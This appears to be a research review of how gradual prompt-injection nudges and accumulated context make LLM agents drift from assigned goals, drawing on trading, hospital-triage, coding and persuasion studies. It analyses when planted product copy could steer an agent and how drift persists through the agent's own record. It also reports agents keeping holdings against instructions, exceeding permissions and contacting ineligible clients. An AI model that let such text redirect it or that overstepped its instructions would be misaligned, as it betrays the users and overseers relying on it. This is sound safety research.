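The other experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights. The tested models played the customer rather than the agent that uses the tools. Their divergence again stayed within a fairly narrow range, and reminders on the fourth and seventh turns lowered their average divergence by 6% to 12%.

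For injected nudges, the biggest difficulty is the choice of reference model. The reference, GPT-4.1, received the original goal but also read the same conversation as the tested model, so the measured divergence would have been zero if the conflicting instructions had moved both models equally. The measure can therefore miss the drift an attacker wants, and it can stay stable while both models move steadily away from the task. A real plateau would be reassuring only if the divergence were low. An o1-based judge gave the simulated customers an average alignment score below 3 out of 5 when they received no reminders, although the paper reports baseline scores above 4 elsewhere.

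### Longer pressure on newer models

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model try to persuade another, either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, over two to ten rounds. The persuaded models' stated opinions changed early and then stayed about the same. Their behaviour, measured by asking for actions or tool choices that implied a position, kept changing as the conversation went on. The continued change in behaviour is more worrying for an agent, because its stated views could suggest that the drift had stopped while its actions were still changing.

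Geng and colleagues also had models read political books without anyone arguing with them, in amounts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. More reading generally led to larger shifts with conservative books, but with progressive books any shift tended to come early, and much more text made little difference.

Geng and colleagues then tried to find out which sentences were responsible. They blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each survey question. Grok 4's shift rate with the conservative books had been 90%, and it stayed between 83% and 90% after the blanking. Giving the model only the most relevant sentences had no consistent effect either. They conclude that the broad framing of the text contributed more to the shifts than any specific information in it, although they admit that their way of picking relevant sentences captures only surface similarity. They measured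 the shifts immediately after the reading and didn't test whether they faded.

*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) placed agents with extremist values among other agents and tracked the whole group's drift round by round. The drift grew steadily over all five rounds in a simulated financial crisis, but in a simulated epidemic over 96% of the final drift appeared in the first round. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved almost as far as the other models in the first round, then moved most of the way back. Among the Claude agents that hadn't started as extremists, the average drift fell from 2.455 to 0.738 while the interaction continued.

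With a suitable survival rate, the fading model can roughly reproduce two of these three curves. It can't reproduce the Claude result, because a constant push in the model never produces a rise followed by a fall. Something in the agents' response to the pressure must have changed over time, perhaps because they came to recognise it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that when two copies of the same model debate for 20 turns, they tend to end up in a region characteristic of that model. If agents behave similarly, where a long run levels off may depend on the model as well as on the nudges.

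### From conversations to tool outputs

All these experiments apply pressure through conversation or assigned reading. Text that an agent finds on a web page has less authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source and gives tool outputs no authority of their own. According to *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's constitution similarly tells Claude to take instructions only from its principals, the parties it works for, and to be wary of information from sources it doesn't trust. The advice about information is more relevant to nudges, since a nudge may contain no instruction.

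Models don't always follow these ranks. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data. The commands that the model was least likely to mistake for text from a more trusted source succeeded 2% of the time, while those it was most likely to mistake succeeded 70% of the time. A nudge written as ordinary product copy reads as product copy, so the model probably won't mistake it for the user's instructions, and the nudge can only influence the agent as evidence about kettles.

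Passive exposure also seems to move models less than argument does. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated positions when another model tried to persuade it with information, 13.5% after reading and 1.7% after doing its own web research. The persuasion tests used safety and moral dilemmas while the reading and research tests used political questions, so the gap is only suggestive. The research agents also tended to keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents, which limits how much outside text can build up. But GPT-5's behaviour changed in 9.9% of cases after research, about as often as after reading, even though its stated positions rarely changed.

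The theorem's main form lets the attacker choose each message to suit the conversation so far, but an attacker who can't see the agent's replies faces a stricter version. Text planted in advance has to push in the right direction whatever the agent has read or done by then. The attacker usually can't control the reading order either, which matters if effects fade, because the nudges just before a decision then have the most effect. There is little evidence on how position matters, even for single commands. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) treats the position of the planted text as a variable, and notes that InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark with 1,054 test cases, always puts it in the first tool output.

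The user's request normally stays in the context and can counteract drift at every step, but its effect may be weak. In Dongre and colleagues' customer-service test, reminders lowered the divergence even though they only restated a goal the model already had, which suggests that an old instruction has less effect than a fresh one.

The growing record of the agent's own actions may help the attacker. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested agents in a stock-trading simulation and found that most recent models resisted pressure to abandon their goal. But several of the same models drifted when they took over a run in which a weaker model had already drifted. One likely reason is that models tend to continue patterns in their context. If an agent's first small concession makes the next one easier, its shift could grow between nudges instead of fading. In the illustrative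 model, a survival rate of 110% would bring the total past 1.0 after seven steps of 0.12, compared with nine when nothing fades.

Nudges also don't have to look harmful, so the theorem's threshold may not apply to them. In the theorem, the attacker takes small steps because the model would refuse the whole request, but that reason disappears if the request looks harmless. If no safeguard would block one page that argues strongly for the expensive brand, that page alone may work just as well. Spreading the argument over many pages helps the attacker only if a strong page would arouse suspicion, or if several mild ones together would persuade the agent more than the strong one could.

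## Measuring goal drift over long runs under pressure

Measuring whether an agent's goal drift fades, levels off or grows requires a long task in which a program can score every action. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built one in *Technical Report*. An agent manages a portfolio of shares while news and emails push it towards a goal other than its own. Several later studies of goal drift build on this task, though it doesn't test indirect prompt injection because nobody plants text in a tool output.

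### The trading simulation

The agent plays a portfolio manager at Apex Capital, a fictional hedge fund. Its system prompt gives it the goal of either maximising the fund's profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each step is one quarter. A user message lists the available shares and their growth forecasts, and the agent has a budget to invest. It uses simulated tools to look up emissions, buy and sell shares and check its holdings, and then ends the quarter.

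The two goals always conflict. In a sample quarter, analysts forecast growth of 8% to 11% for three high-emission companies and less than 2% for the other three. Each purchase therefore shows which goal the agent is following, without relying on the agent's own account. Arike and colleagues judge only behaviour and make no claims about the model's internal states.

About every fifth quarter, management tells the agent that no shares are on sale. This interrupts a routine that might otherwise lead the agent to keep repeating its last answer. It also shows that management is present and would give an order if it wanted a new strategy, so drift is harder to excuse as a guess at the employer's wishes.

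The simulation has four settings. In the baseline, the agent pursues its assigned goal without interference. In the pressure setting, it faces 30 quarters of unwelcome news and complaints. In the goal-switching setting, the system prompt instructs it to pursue the opposite goal first, as a means to the assigned one, and then switch back. The last setting combines the two, with the pressure starting when the agent is due to switch back.

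The pressure also takes four forms:

- news articles in which the fund struggles or its competitors succeed with a different strategy;
- emails from clients and staff who are unhappy with the fund's direction;
- requests for help with unrelated technical problems, which serve as distractions;
- favourable news about the fund, which appears only after the agent has begun to drift and encourages it to continue.

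None of these texts contains an instruction to change the agent's goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a large pool of them, and the researchers checked them by hand. They ran each evaluation with 20 random seeds, which determine the texts an agent sees, so different models faced the same pressure. Most of this pressure is fixed in advance, but the favourable news depends on the agent's actions.

While designing the study, Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest. An email about helping pension funds, for example, influenced agents more than a blunt demand. They give no figures, so this is only an informal observation, but it fits OpenAI's report that the most effective recent injections resemble social engineering.

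### Drift through action and through inaction

Let $a_t$ be the amount the agent invests at step $t$ in shares that suit its assigned goal, and let $b_t$ be the money it has available, including the proceeds of any sales. Over the scored part of a run, the share of money that goes to the assigned goal is

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_t a_t}{\sum_t b_t}.$$

Drift through action is the amount by which this share falls below its value in the baseline run:

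$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}}).$$

If the agent puts 80% of its money into suitable shares in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

Unspent money also counts as drift. In one published transcript, an agent that should have been minimising emissions cited stakeholders' concerns and decided to put half of its $21.3 million into high-emission companies. Those shares weren't on sale that quarter, so the purchases failed and the money went unspent. The agent's score was the same as if the purchases had gone through. That seems right here, but an agent that forgot to invest would get the same score.

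Drift through inaction applies only after goal switching, when the agent still owns shares it bought for the temporary goal. Let $\psi$ be the share of the portfolio's value in such holdings at the end of the run. Then

$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_{\text{test}} - \psi_{\text{baseline}}).$$

An agent that ends with 30% of its portfolio in these shares, against 5% in the baseline run, scores 0.25.

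Both scores replace negative values with zero before averaging over the 20 seeds, so chance alone can produce a positive average. Suppose an agent's share is ten points below the baseline in half the runs and ten points above it in the other half. It hasn't drifted on average, but its score is 0.05. Very small positive scores are therefore weak evidence of drift.

### The 2025 results

The four models in the study, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Every model drifted under pressure when given a weak goal statement, which only names the goal. Scores for drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions.

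The more capable models did worse on the profit goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether the models drifted more with the profit goal because of their own preferences or because the two sets of messages differed slightly.

A strong goal statement adds that the assigned goal is the agent's only goal, and that the agent must spend its whole budget on it and completely ignore the other concern. This wording significantly reduced drift in every model and in both directions, and little drift remained in the pressure setting. The more capable models improved more in relative terms.

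All the baseline runs used the strong statement, so the scores for the weak statement combine the effect of the pressure with the effect of the weaker wording. If an agent with the weak statement would have invested only 70% in suitable shares even without pressure, half of the 0.2 in the earlier example would come from the wording, not the emails. GPT-4o seems unlikely to abandon high-growth shares almost completely if nobody complained, so pressure probably accounts for most of the highest scores. It is less clear how much of a score like 0.25 it explains.

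The strong statement also names the competing goal and dismisses it in advance. A user who asks for the cheapest suitable kettle can't name and dismiss a brand they have never heard of.

Arike and colleagues also considered the objection that the messages might persuade the agent it was pursuing its assigned goal badly, rather than that it should pursue a different one. They tried to avoid this by using arguments unrelated to the assigned goal, such as pensioners' need for higher returns when the agent's goal was low emissions. But such arguments can still bear on the assigned goal. In a sample email from the later study by Menon and colleagues, a pension fund makes renewing its contract conditional on a change of strategy. A manager who cared only about emissions might compromise to keep that client, because losing it could leave less money to invest in clean companies.

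### Returning to the original goal

Goal switching caused more drift than pressure alone, even with a strong goal statement. In the goal-switching runs, the agent's assigned goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund had $5 billion under management. The researchers chose when the fund would reach that total, and the agent had to check the total with a tool to notice. The profit phase lasted 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the agent's behaviour over the next ten. The longest profit phases averaged about 91,000 tokens, and the longest complete runs exceeded 140,000.

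All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, and adding pressure increased the drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through action in all 240 of its goal-switching runs and showed only slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions.

Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Without pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku invested its new money almost perfectly. But the longer the profit phase lasted, the more of its old high-emission shares it kept, even though the system prompt had told it to sell them. A monitor that checked only new purchases would have detected almost no drift. The shopping equivalent is an agent that recovers from the nudges but never removes the attacker's kettle from its shortlist.

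The 20 runs per condition are not fully independent. For each model, Arike and colleagues continued a single recorded profit phase 20 times, so anything unusual in that recording would have affected every run. They also replaced recordings in which the agent ended the phase with less than 95% of its portfolio in profit-oriented shares. They attribute the drift mainly to the agents' tendency to continue patterns in their earlier behaviour.

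At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following. Models that had drifted more generally stated a goal different from the assigned one more often. But after profit phases of 32 or 64 quarters without pressure, GPT-4o had higher drift scores than Claude 3.5 Haiku and stated a drifted goal less often. Asking an agent about its goal can therefore miss some of the drift. Geng and colleagues similarly found that models' behaviour can keep changing after their stated opinions have settled.

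### A score that lets the agent recover

A cumulative score remembers every early mistake. Menon and colleagues replaced it with one based on how the agent's money is divided at a given time. If $A_t$ is the amount in shares that suit the assigned goal, $M_t$ the amount in shares that suit the competing goal, and $B_t$ the total budget, then

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{A_t - M_t}{B_t}\right).$$

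An agent that puts 70% of its budget in suitable shares and 30% in unsuitable ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. When all the money is invested, the score equals the fraction of the budget in unsuitable shares. Uninvested cash counts half as much as money in unsuitable shares, so an agent that holds only cash scores 0.5.

Suppose an agent divides each quarter's money equally between the two kinds of shares for ten quarters. In the eleventh, it sells the unsuitable shares and invests correctly from then on. Its state-based score immediately drops from 0.5 to 0. Compared with a perfect baseline and ignoring price changes, its cumulative score for drift through action is still about 0.14 after 30 quarters.

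The state-based score is better for testing whether small nudges add up, because it can show their effects fading from one quarter to the next. But the formula includes no baseline run, so it can't separate the effect of pressure from ordinary bad investing.

### The 2026 repeat

Menon and colleagues ran their experiments between December 2025 and February 2026. They tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without extended reasoning, and included GPT-4o mini for comparison. The assigned goal was profit, the one from which the 2025 models had drifted furthest. Over 30 quarters of pressure with ten seeds, GPT-4o mini drifted, while drift in every newer model stayed at about zero, apart from minor fluctuations.

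The drift in GPT-4o mini shows that the pressure could still move a model. But the repeat used an even stronger goal statement than the strong one from 2025, with an added instruction to sell earlier investments that no longer suited the goal. The 2025 models had also drifted little under pressure when they had a strong statement, so the fair comparison is with those low scores rather than with the range of 0.51 to 0.93. The repeat doesn't show how the newer models would behave with a goal stated in one plain sentence. Menon and colleagues also left out the distracting requests because early tests suggested that these lengthened the runs without adding much drift.

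Goal switching still caused some failures. The researchers reversed the order of the goals, so the agent minimised emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then had to maximise profits. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch, and most had low drift scores afterwards. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the main exceptions. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B correctly noted that profit was now its only objective and identified two low-emission shares as the best ones to sell. It kept them anyway, on the grounds that it had no explicit order to sell.

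The same team built a second simulation, in which the agent orders the queue in a hospital emergency room. Its assigned goal is to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths press it to put the most seriously ill first. The score is

$$GD_t = \frac{\text{pairs of patients in the wrong order}}{\text{pairs that could be in the wrong order}}.$$

With two insured and two uninsured patients, four pairs could be in the wrong order. If the queue runs insured, uninsured, insured, uninsured, one of the four pairs is wrong, so the score is 0.25.

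Over 45 steps with five seeds, most of the newer models again had low drift scores, but Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning drifted more. Many people would welcome this drift, since the competing goal is ordinary medical triage. A model that departs from its instructions to save a dying patient may be less willing to do so to benefit a kettle manufacturer.

### Measurements on later models

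No trading-simulation scores seem to be available for the leading models of late 2026. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testing still lacks a general criterion for goal drift, and describes the proposed measures as early and non-standardised. Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation to compare future models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A run of thirty quarters is also short by current standards, even though each quarter involves several tool calls. Vending-Bench 2, a test of running a simulated business, takes about 2,000 turns, according to a slide from the company Andon Labs published by AI Engineer (2026).

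The nearest result for newer models comes from *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026), a benchmark in which agents customise language models for customers. The customers press for a required safety procedure to give way by citing deadlines, their authority or the money they have already spent. Each figure is the share of 30 trials in which the agent followed the procedure:

| Model | No pressure | Deadline | Authority | Money already spent |
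|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 87% | 20% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper attributes the failures to less capable models, but GPT-5.4 mini, one of the cheaper models, followed the procedure every time. The trials also test a single safety decision, so they don't show whether the same models would keep to a goal over hundreds of steps.

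*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) adapted the 2025 measures to ordinary office pressure. An agent at a fictional Hong Kong asset management firm had to email quarterly updates to clients who met three conditions, including consent to marketing. A manager then complained up to six times that the agent had reached too few people, but never named a new group or waived a condition. Most runs used deepseek-chat, which is not a frontier model.

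The agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs when the system prompt left out the conditions, and in either two or four of 15 when it included them (the paper's figures disagree). This supports the idea that a loosely worded task leaves more room for drift. But Voroshilov didn't run the vague prompt without pressure, so it is unclear how many of the 13 failures the complaints caused. An agent that has never seen the conditions also can't drift from them in the usual sense. When the number of complaints rose from three to six, failures rose from two runs to four, which is too small a change in 15 runs to show that the pressure accumulated.

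The study's most useful contribution to measurement is distinguishing between searching for people and contacting them. In every run under sustained pressure, the agent made at least one search that dropped a condition, even when the conditions were in its prompt, but it rarely emailed the ineligible people it found. A score based only on the emails would miss the dropped conditions in most of these runs.

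Safder et al. (2026) found accidental drift in trading agents, whose instructions, such as to preserve capital, lost influence as market information accumulated. In simulated crashes, the behavioural gap between agents with and without periodic reminders grew 4.4-fold from the first quarter of the simulation to the last. A long injection experiment therefore needs baseline runs of the same length.

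Other studies use "drift" for different behaviour. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to mean exceeding the agent's permissions. Models that completed more tasks tended to do this more often. The violations usually weren't necessary, since for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without crossing a boundary. An agent that oversteps its permissions to finish the user's task may be pursuing its assigned goal too single-mindedly, and could still score zero for goal drift.

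### Pressure through user messages

The main limitation for studying gradual injection is that the trading simulation delivers its pressure in user messages, which models trust more than tool outputs. The news and emails arrive alongside the list of shares. The 2025 scores may therefore overstate how much drift the same texts could cause on a web page. The near-zero scores of the newer models are somewhat reassuring, because those models resisted the pressure even when it came through the more trusted channel.

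Menon and colleagues also tested whether a user message alone could override the system prompt. They gave agents the profit goal in the system prompt, then a user message telling them to minimise emissions instead, and applied no other pressure. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 kept to the profit goal in all ten runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user message, although both had resisted 30 quarters of indirect pressure.

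One blunt command worked better than many nudges on those two models, which had resisted the nudges. An attacker using gradual injection would hope for the opposite. The result may not apply to tool outputs, because a user often has the right to change an agent's task and a web page does not.

Agents can also drift when the pressure comes through a less trusted channel. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put the pressure in code comments. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted over 12 coding tasks, mostly when the comments appealed to security or privacy.

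The trading agent also has an advantage over the kettle buyer, because its system prompt guarantees that the news and forecasts are accurate, and the forecasts always make clear which shares will grow fastest. The emails can push the agent toward a different goal, but they can't mislead it about which shares are the most profitable, whereas a seller's product page can mislead the kettle buyer about which kettles are reliable.

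## Why agents drift: the pull of their own earlier actions

In the trading simulation, agents were assigned the goal of keeping emissions low. They drifted from it most after a long phase in which they had followed instructions to pursue the opposite goal, profit. Arike and colleagues considered three explanations. The system prompt may lose influence as more text separates it from the agent's latest step. The agent may imitate the pattern of its own earlier replies. Or it may be poor at reminding itself of its goal. They tested these explanations with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time.

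### Distance from the instructions

To test whether distance caused the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single user message of the same length that repeated one token. The agent then faced ten quarters of pressure to pursue profit. If distance were the cause, this filler should have led to about as much drift as the real profit phase. It led to much less in every model, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's drift through inaction, and longer filler made little difference.

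The result makes distance alone an unlikely cause of drift. But a repeated token is easier to ignore than forty pages of kettle reviews, so the result provides little evidence about distraction by meaningful text.

### Imitation of earlier replies

For the imitation test, the researchers kept the user messages from the profit phase but replaced all the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with a sentence of random strings. The context then contained up to 32 quarters of gibberish replies to the agent's employer. An agent that only imitated this record would never call a tool again and would get the maximum drift score. Drift scores did rise with the number of gibberish replies.

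The statistics behind this result are weak. For each model, Arike and colleagues correlated the scores with those from the original goal-switching runs, across five lengths of the profit phase. The correlations ran from 0.16 to 0.89 for the gibberish, compared with −0.48 to 0.77 for the filler. With only five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and just one of the six gibberish correlations did. Arike and colleagues call the evidence "only suggestive". Even a significant correlation wouldn't prove much, because any two scores that both rise with the length of the phase will be correlated.

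The test suggests that models continue the pattern in their record even when it is nonsense. It doesn't suggest that they take a goal from the record, because gibberish contains no competing goal. An agent that simply stops calling tools is still scored as drifting, because it leaves its money unspent.

### Reasoning about the goal

In the last of the three ablations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had drifted least, and GPT-4o mini, which had drifted most, each continued from a profit phase recorded by the other. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's record than after its own, at every length. Sonnet scored above zero for drift through action for the first time after GPT-4o mini's record. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, and a large gap between the two models remained with either record.

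Arike and colleagues conclude that imitation is the main cause and reasoning a secondary one. The swap can't fully separate the two, because GPT-4o mini might do better when given Sonnet's record either by reasoning from the reminders in it or by copying Sonnet's habit of writing them.

The researchers also tested a more mundane explanation, that a longer profit phase leaves the agent with a larger and more complicated portfolio, which might be harder to clean up. They kept the portfolio and the system prompt but emptied the rest of the context, and they applied no pressure. Drift then no longer rose significantly with the length of the profit phase, so something in the accumulated text was responsible. The filler test suggests that its content mattered rather than its amount. However, emptying the context removed the user's messages as well as the agent's.

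If imitation is the main cause of drift, it should also protect agents that start well from drifting. That would explain why the same models hardly drifted under pressure alone when they had a strong goal statement, because they could keep repeating their early, correct choices. Their earlier actions hindered them only when they had to change what they were doing.

### The same pull in other tasks

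*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner test of imitation. The researchers gave models a list that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, making a chosen share of them wrong, and then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They checked only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so errors carried over from earlier turns did not count.

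Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose, even though its length stayed the same. Very large models stayed almost perfectly accurate over 100 turns when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason at length before answering, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

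Adding numbers is very different from pursuing a goal. Sinha and colleagues also examined tasks closer to agents' ordinary work. They read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged by hand that roughly 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled this effect. Which step in such a task was the mistake is often debatable.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured models' attention to different parts of the context in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*. They found that tokens in a new reply attend disproportionately to tokens near the same position in earlier replies. The tenth token, for example, attends disproportionately to tokens around the tenth position. As the context grew, the share of attention on the agent's earlier replies kept rising, while the share on the user's messages stayed about the same. User messages were accumulating too,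 so the amount of text doesn't fully explain the difference.

Periodically deleting all but the latest exchange raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight simulated tasks from 54.4 to 68.9. Adding a summary of the deleted part gave 68.8, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing the old replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) similarly reports that in ordinary conversations, replacing a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often didn't make its answers worse. However, attention is only a rough guide to what influences a model, and Wan and colleagues tested small or old models on performance rather than drift.

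### Taking over a drifted run

Menon and colleagues tested whether newer models that had resisted the pressure would drift if they were given the history of a model that had already drifted. They took one 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini, assigned to maximise profits, had drifted towards low emissions. Each newer model then took over for ten more quarters while the pressure continued, with GPT-4o mini's messages in the context as though the newer model had written them.

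Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B called a renewable-energy holding central to the fund's "commitment to sustainability", which was not part of its assigned goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually named the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to maximising profits. Most models' results varied a lot between runs, even though every run began from the same record.

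Taking over was harder for the newer models after goal switching. GPT-4o mini first spent 16 or 32 quarters minimising emissions, as instructed, and then ten more in which it should have maximised profits, before the newer models took over. The table shows which models consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

| Model | After 30 quarters of pressure | After a 16-quarter emissions phase | After a 32-quarter emissions phase |
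|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | no | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | no | yes | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | no | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | no | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | no | no | no |
| Qwen3-235B | no | no | no |

GPT-5.1 was the only model to recover every time. Even GPT-5 mini's success after the pressure run depended on the wording of the system prompt. When Menon and colleagues repeated that takeover without the sentence telling the agent to reinvest money from earlier purchases, GPT-5 mini no longer kept fully to the profit goal. The sentence made little difference to the other models, and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more with it. A model that drifts under the vaguer prompt may be uncertain what its employer wants, or it may be interpreting the prompt to suit its own leanings.

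In the 32-quarter takeover, most of the models that failed invested new money in profitable shares, but they failed because they didn't sell the green shares GPT-4o mini had bought. This makes it harder to tell whether they were imitating the record, because they had also inherited a portfolio that would have given them a high drift score even if they had never read GPT-4o mini's reasoning. Arike and colleagues separated the two effects for the 2024 models by emptying the context, but Menon and colleagues don't report such a test for the newer ones.

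### Reversing the goal

Models can sometimes recognise their own writing and tend to prefer it, so Menon and colleagues suspected that an agent's own record might influence it more than another model's would. In their goal-reversal test, a model maximised profits for 15 quarters. The researchers then edited the original system prompt to make the goal minimising emissions, without announcing the change, and let the same model continue for ten quarters. The pressure opposed the model's current goal throughout.

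Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently carried on maximising profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. In one transcript, that model noticed with alarm that its earlier purchases were the opposite of what its instructions required, and decided to sell them all. (It had in fact done nothing wrong, since the instructions had changed behind its back.)

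The results don't settle whether a model's own record has a stronger pull than another model's. Standard Gemini 2.5 Flash easily abandoned its own record but failed to abandon GPT-4o mini's, the opposite of what the researchers had suspected. But the two tests also differed in length and in how consistent the record was. A fair comparison would put a model through the same reversal twice, once after its own record and once after another model's.

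### Obedience to the system prompt

Menon and colleagues compared models' drift resistance with their results on an instruction-hierarchy test, to see whether the models that most strictly put the system prompt above user messages also resist drift best. In that test, a user message openly contradicted the profit goal in the system prompt. They counted a run as obedient if its average drift score over ten quarters was below 0.2.

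The two GPT models fit the expectation that models which follow the system prompt more are harder to move. They followed it in every run and were among the hardest to move. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, yet it adopted GPT-4o mini's drift and failed the goal reversal test. The Gemini models were exceptions in the other direction. They usually followed the user's contradictory message, but they switched goals reliably in the reversal test, and the reasoning version recovered fully from one of the takeovers. Reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 follow the system prompt more often but had no such effect on Gemini.

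One likely reason for the mismatch is that the two situations require different skills. In the hierarchy test, two people give conflicting orders, and the model must decide who has more authority. A drifted record contains only purchases and the reasons for them, with no conflicting order. A model may be able to identify whom to obey and still fail to detect that its recent actions depart from what that person asked for. Seven newer models are too few to measure the relationship well, but Qwen3-235B is enough to show that obeying the system prompt doesn't guarantee resistance to drift.

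This matters for prompt injection because developers rank instructions by source, with tool outputs at the bottom. The ranking can help an agent reject an order on a web page. It helps much less once the page has influenced a decision, because the agent then treats that decision as its own earlier work.

### Recovery in the emergency room

The models recovered much better in the hospital simulation. When they took over from a drifted GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. When they took over after goal switching, only Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. These experiments used five seeds per condition, half as many as most of the trading experiments, so small differences between models mean little.

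Menon and colleagues suggest that agents may recover better in the hospital because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and they also mention the lengths of the runs and the models' own values as possible causes. Another difference is that mistakes in the queue don't last, because up to four patients leave at each step and the agent can immediately reorder the rest. A bad portfolio stays until someone sells it. The better recovery in the hospital would therefore fit the explanation that part of the drift in the trading takeovers came from the inherited shares rather than the inherited text.

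Although the hospital setting was easier in some respects, the Gemini models and GPT-5 mini ended up with more drift there than in the trading simulation when they carried out the whole goal-switching task themselves.

### How a nudge could outlast its own words

Suppose the kettle-buying agent reads a tool output containing a few sentences of sales copy for an expensive brand. It then puts that brand at the top of its shortlist and notes that reliability matters most. The shortlist and the note are now in the agent's own record, and it may build on them for the rest of the run. If the developer's software later clears old tool results to save space, the sales copy disappears but the note remains. A nudge that changes a few early actions could therefore influence the agent more through the record of those actions than through its own words.

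A nudge can cause drift this way only if it changes an early action and that action then influences later ones. There is reasonable evidence for the second step in some models. But the newer trading agents inherited at least 26 quarters of another model's record, which is much more than a few misjudged kettles. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, accuracy depended on the share of wrong answers in the history, so a handful among many correct ones would probably have had a limited effect. If correct early choices protect an agent, a nudge that arrives after thirty sensible comparisons would probably also have less effect than one that arrives at the start.

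The evidence from newer models is weakest for the first step. These models hardly drifted under pressure when they ran the trading simulation from the beginning, so they never created a drifted record of their own to continue. The researchers instead gave them one from GPT-4o mini. The takeovers show how such a record can affect a newer model, but not that nudges would lead the same model to produce one.

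The coding experiment by Saebo and colleagues comes closer, because the agents wrote their own record while they read planted comments. In one condition, the system prompt told GPT-5 mini to favour speed over a security check, and comments in the code argued for the check. The model followed the system prompt at first, but by the ninth of the 12 tasks it was violating it in all ten runs. The same model ignored 30 quarters of emails in the trading simulation. The growing record may have contributed to the rise in violations, but the comments were accumulating too, and Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that they did little causal analysis. Some of the comments in the study were also explicit orders rather than nudges.

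A ready-made record may be a poor substitute for one the model wrote itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' earlier replies that contradicted their usual preferences, such as preferring independent games to blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on the method, and never disowned a passage it had written. It also often returned to its usual preference without mentioning the insertion. If newer models partly discount a record that doesn't fit them, the takeovers understate how strongly the models' own mistakes would pull them.

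Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model recognised an insertion, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. A model probably has no settled preference between kettle brands, so it may have less of a usual answer to return to.

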